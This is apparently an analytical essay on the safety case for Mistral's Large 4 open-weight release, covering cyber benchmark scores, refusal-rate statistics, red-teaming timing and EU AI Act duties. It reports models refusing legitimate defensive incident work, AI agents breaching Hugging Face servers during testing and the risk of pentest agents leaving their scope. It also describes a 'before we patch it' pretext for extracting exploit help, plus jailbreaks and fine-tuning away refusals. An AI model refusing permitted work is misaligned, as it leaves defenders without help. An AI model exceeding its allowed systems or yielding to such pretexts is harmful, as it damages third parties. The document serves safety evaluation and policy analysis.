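The security scores also reflect both a model's skill and whether it refuses the task. Mistral explains that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on the reproduce-and-patch test because they refuse to do it. Large 4 had the highest score, 82%, but some of its strongest competitors had refused the test. Refusals might also explain why GLM-5.3 scored only 29% on CyberGym-E2E while GLM-5.3 Flash scored 74%.

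The scores of other open models matter most in judging the risk of publishing the weights. Mistral reports a score of 51% for Large 4 on the overall Cyber Index, behind two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. These scores are hard to reconcile with Pierre Stock's claim that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. But they are reassuring about the release, because they suggest that attackers already had other models to use.

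That reassurance applies only to finding, reproducing and patching flaws in code, which is what the index measures. A large attack also involves moving between machines and avoiding detection. Large 4 might help more with those parts of an attack, since it narrowly led the open models on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents working through a computer's command line.

### What the 96.6% refusal rate measures

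Mistral's refusal rate is an average over the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT contain requests that a chatbot should decline, while AgentHarm contains harmful multi-step tasks for models that can use tools. Mistral also ran the prompts on four other open models and reports refusal rates of 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Gemma-4-31B and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The comparison does not include either model that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index.

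The number soon acquired a grander meaning. Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* lists it under the heading "sovereign shield" (translated).

The result may rest on rather few prompts. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, and only ten of them are about malware and hacking. If Mistral gave the three test sets equal weight and asked each question once, a single changed answer among those ten would move the average by 3.3 points, about twice the improvement from the preview to the release. A difference that small is weak evidence for Mistral's claim that "safety has improved alongside capability".

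Mistral also seems to have tested direct requests, without anyone trying to talk the model round. A real attacker can rephrase a request and try again. If Large 4 fails to refuse 3.4% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.966^20 ≈ 50%.

Attempts are not really independent, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a similar one. But skilled attackers learn from each refusal, which raises their chance of success. Multi-turn attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against Large 2, and a similar test of Large 4 would be much more informative than the 96.6% figure.

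In Mistral's own results, Large 4 refuses nearly all the requests in the harmful test sets but reproduces real vulnerabilities when the task is to patch them. Mistral says the model's guardrails distinguish defensive tasks from malicious ones. But the model cannot check who is asking, so it relies heavily on how the person describes the task. Someone who wants to exploit a flaw in an open-source program could ask Large 4 to confirm that the flaw is real "before we patch it", and then never write the patch. The guardrails may still stop requests with no plausible defensive purpose, such as help with extorting a hospital.

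All of this applies to unaltered copies. Fine-tuning can remove refusals once the weights are public, and altered copies will be common because Mistral sells customisation. In a testimonial in the release post, the American consultancy Booz Allen praises how far it can tailor the model to its missions and clients. Mistral does not appear to have published a refusal rate for a fine-tuned copy.

Removing the refusals would probably not raise Large 4's CyberGym-E2E score much, since the model already does the task. A more useful experiment would be to train Large 4 to attack systems and measure how much it improves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. No such result is public for Large 4.

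### Whether refusals hinder defenders

Mistral argues that the refusals of closed models hurt defenders rather than attackers. A defender often has to start by proving that a flaw is real, which a safety filter may misclassify as preparing an attack. Attackers use jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) to get help from the same models. Mistral adds that losing access to a model during an incident "can itself become a critical security risk". When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, customers lost access to them for nearly three weeks, according to Nolan.

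An incident the following month supports the argument about refusals. Nolan recounts that OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing, and Hugging Face's team tried to respond using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Anthropic's models refused much of the work because of their guardrails, and the team then switched to an open model from Z.AI.

This is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, since the team was dealing with a real breach. But a closed provider could have met the team's need by checking who they were and relaxing its model's refusals. Mistral did something similar in October, when it gave vetted partners a less moderated version of Large 4. The argument about refusals justifies that step, but not giving the weights to everybody three weeks later.

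The worry about losing access is a stronger argument, because a provider that grants special access can also withdraw it. But Mistral could have given copies of the weights to banks, hospitals and security companies without publishing them. Full publication mainly benefits people who would never pass vetting or would never apply, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. It would be hard to provide that benefit in any other way.

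Releasing Large 4 gives attackers the same tool as defenders. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, describes it in the headline as a neural network for defence that people can use for attacks. Begeek's *Avec Le Chonk, Mistral place le contrôle des données au premier plan* (2026) also mentions the risk of malicious use alongside Mistral's performance claims. Stanciuc reports that a compressed version runs on four NVIDIA B200 or B300 chips. This is powerful hardware, but an organised criminal group could probably rent it.

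Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on who can act faster. A defender has to find a flaw, fix it and get users to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one system that is still vulnerable. Mistral's partners had up to 23 days with the less moderated model before its weights became public. That was enough time to scan some of their own code, but it did little for anyone else.

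Hugging Face's experience also makes Large 4 look less necessary, because the team had found a useful open model three months before Large 4 came out. If attackers gained little from Mistral's release because good Chinese models were already available, defenders should have gained little too.

Stock answers that companies may not be able to trust the Chinese models. He told Nolan that such models might become subject to export controls, and that someone could tweak a model to leak a company's secrets. The first worry is weak, because Stock also says that nobody can cut off access to weights once they are public. The second is more persuasive, because a bank has far more to lose from a model that leaks secrets than a thief does. A model from a supplier the bank trusts could therefore help defenders more than attackers. That would be a good reason to publish Large 4 even though similar models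 existed, as long as Mistral can give customers evidence that its model is trustworthy.

### Training during the tests

Mistral kept training Large 4 while outsiders were testing it. According to the published figures, the version released on 29 October completed nearly 50% more Terminal-Bench tasks than the preview version. Mistral wrote that the gains were accelerating "with no signs of saturation". Anyone who red-teamed the model in the first week of October was therefore testing a noticeably weaker agent than the one Mistral released.

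Mistral did retest some things. It gives separate refusal rates for the preview and the released model, and Artificial Analysis produced new cyber scores. Further reinforcement learning can weaken a model's refusals, but Mistral's figures suggest that this did not happen here, at least for direct requests. The refusal check was an improvement on Magistral, for which Mistral reported none.

Rerunning a fixed list of prompts is quick, but red-teaming takes longer because people have to invent new attacks. Mistral's testers may have received the final version, since Mistral could have updated their copies every few days, but this is unclear. Such updates would have been worthwhile because a better agent can complete attacks that an earlier version stopped partway through.

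### CBRN weapons, loss of control and manipulation

Mistral does not appear to have published any results for Large 4 on CBRN weapons, loss of control or harmful manipulation. If the model belongs in the AI Act's upper tier, the Code requires Mistral to assess all three, and the results may be in a confidential report to the AI Office.

Mistral could easily have published a broader refusal rate, because the test sets it used for its cyber figure also contain harmful requests on other subjects. A broader rate would not have shown what the model knows about weapons. But the decision to report only the cyber prompts is consistent with Mistral writing for security buyers.

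The case for a biology test is stronger for Large 4 than for Mistral's earlier models. Mistral says it worked closely with companies in pharmaceuticals, science and other industries to train the model. Knowledge that helps a drug company with its research can overlap with knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The collaboration does not mean that Mistral taught the model anything dangerous, but testing the model with its refusals removed could show how large the overlap is.

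One form of loss of control already matters to Mistral's customers. According to Stanciuc, some of them use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which agents probe a company's own applications for ways to break in. If such an agent goes outside the systems it is supposed to test, it is attacking someone else's. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face during a test three months earlier, and Mensch warns that agents can do unexpected things. A test of whether Large 4 stays within its limits would therefore be useful to both a security company and the AI Office. Mistral may well have run one, but it has not published the results.

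### Outside tests since the release

Outsiders have confirmed more about Large 4's abilities than about its safety. LeMagIT concludes that Artificial Analysis's revised tests support Mistral's claims about cybersecurity but reveal gaps in the model's programming ability. Booz Allen compared Large 4 with other leading cyber models on its own benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It reported that Large 4 matched the others in the share of real flaws found, at an attractive cost. The comparison is useful, but Booz Allen wanted to use the model, and Mistral chose to publish Booz Allen's praise.

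No independent test of Large 4's safeguards seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The model had been out for only five weeks, but Röttger published his results on Mistral 7B soon after its release in 2023. Large 4's size is part of the difficulty. A university group that could retrain a 7-billion-parameter model on its own hardware may be unable to do the same with a trillion parameters, so as Mistral's models grow, outsiders find it harder to provide the scrutiny that the company has long promised from open weights. Testing refusals through Mistral's platform would be much cheaper, and the model's size doesn't prevent it.

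LeMagIT writes that the release of Mistral Large 4's weights reveals little about the model's strengths and flaws. Researchers have to run experiments to discover either.

Orange Cyberdefense plans to test Large 4 in depth, but its plans became public only as Mistral released the weights. Its findings could improve later versions of the model or the service it sells to clients, but they cannot affect the decision to publish Large 4.

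### Law, borrowed safety practice and sales

Some features of the release could have more than one explanation:

| Feature | Most likely explanation | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Less moderated version for vetted testers | Borrowed safety practice | The known feedback was mostly about the product |
| State authorities among the testers | Unclear | They could be customers, security agencies or regulators |
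| Refusal rate on public test sets | Borrowed method, used for sales | Mistral could also use the figure in a report to the AI Office |
| Cyber capability scores | Sales | The same scores are relevant to a legal risk assessment |
| Special cyber version for Orange Cyberdefense | Sales | Little |
| Licence limits on hosting the model | Sales | Little |

Legal compliance is the hardest to detect, because most of what the Code requires would be in private documents. The red-teaming could count as the adversarial testing that the AI Act requires for upper-tier models, and access to a version with fewer safeguards resembles the access that the Code provides for independent evaluators. But Mistral did not mention the Act when it announced the red-teaming. Z.AI had also given security partners early access to GLM-5.3, so Mistral could have copied the idea from either the EU rules or Z.AI.

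The borrowing is clearer for the refusal tests. One of them, AgentHarm, came from the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI safety institute, both part of the safety community in the broad sense. Mistral used this method for measuring harm to tell customers that Large 4 refuses more malicious requests than other open models. This does not make the test worse, and competition over refusal rates might even improve safeguards. But using safety tests in marketing favours those that produce flattering numbers, and a developer has little commercial reason to advertise how much its model could help a novice with a pathogen.

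Orange Cyberdefense announced that, as a "design partner", it would get early access to a variant of Large 4 for advanced cybersecurity work. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) lists penetration testing, vulnerability analysis and incident response among the variant's uses. Goodtech also names Cisco and Cloudflare as early adopters. In November, Airbus extended an agreement with Mistral from aeronautics to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026).

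The variant for Orange Cyberdefense, which Mistral has optimised for penetration testing, is likely to be better at breaking into systems than the standard Large 4, so the standard model's published scores may understate what the variant can do. If Mistral keeps the variant private, it can at least choose who gets it and withdraw it later.

Goodtech reports that the licence for the public weights limits companies that resell Large 4 as a hosted service, and therefore calls the model open-weight but not open-source. This limit protects Mistral's income from cloud companies, but it doesn't stop a criminal who runs the model privately and ignores the licence. It could also make Mistral ineligible for the AI Act's open-source exemption from some documentation duties.
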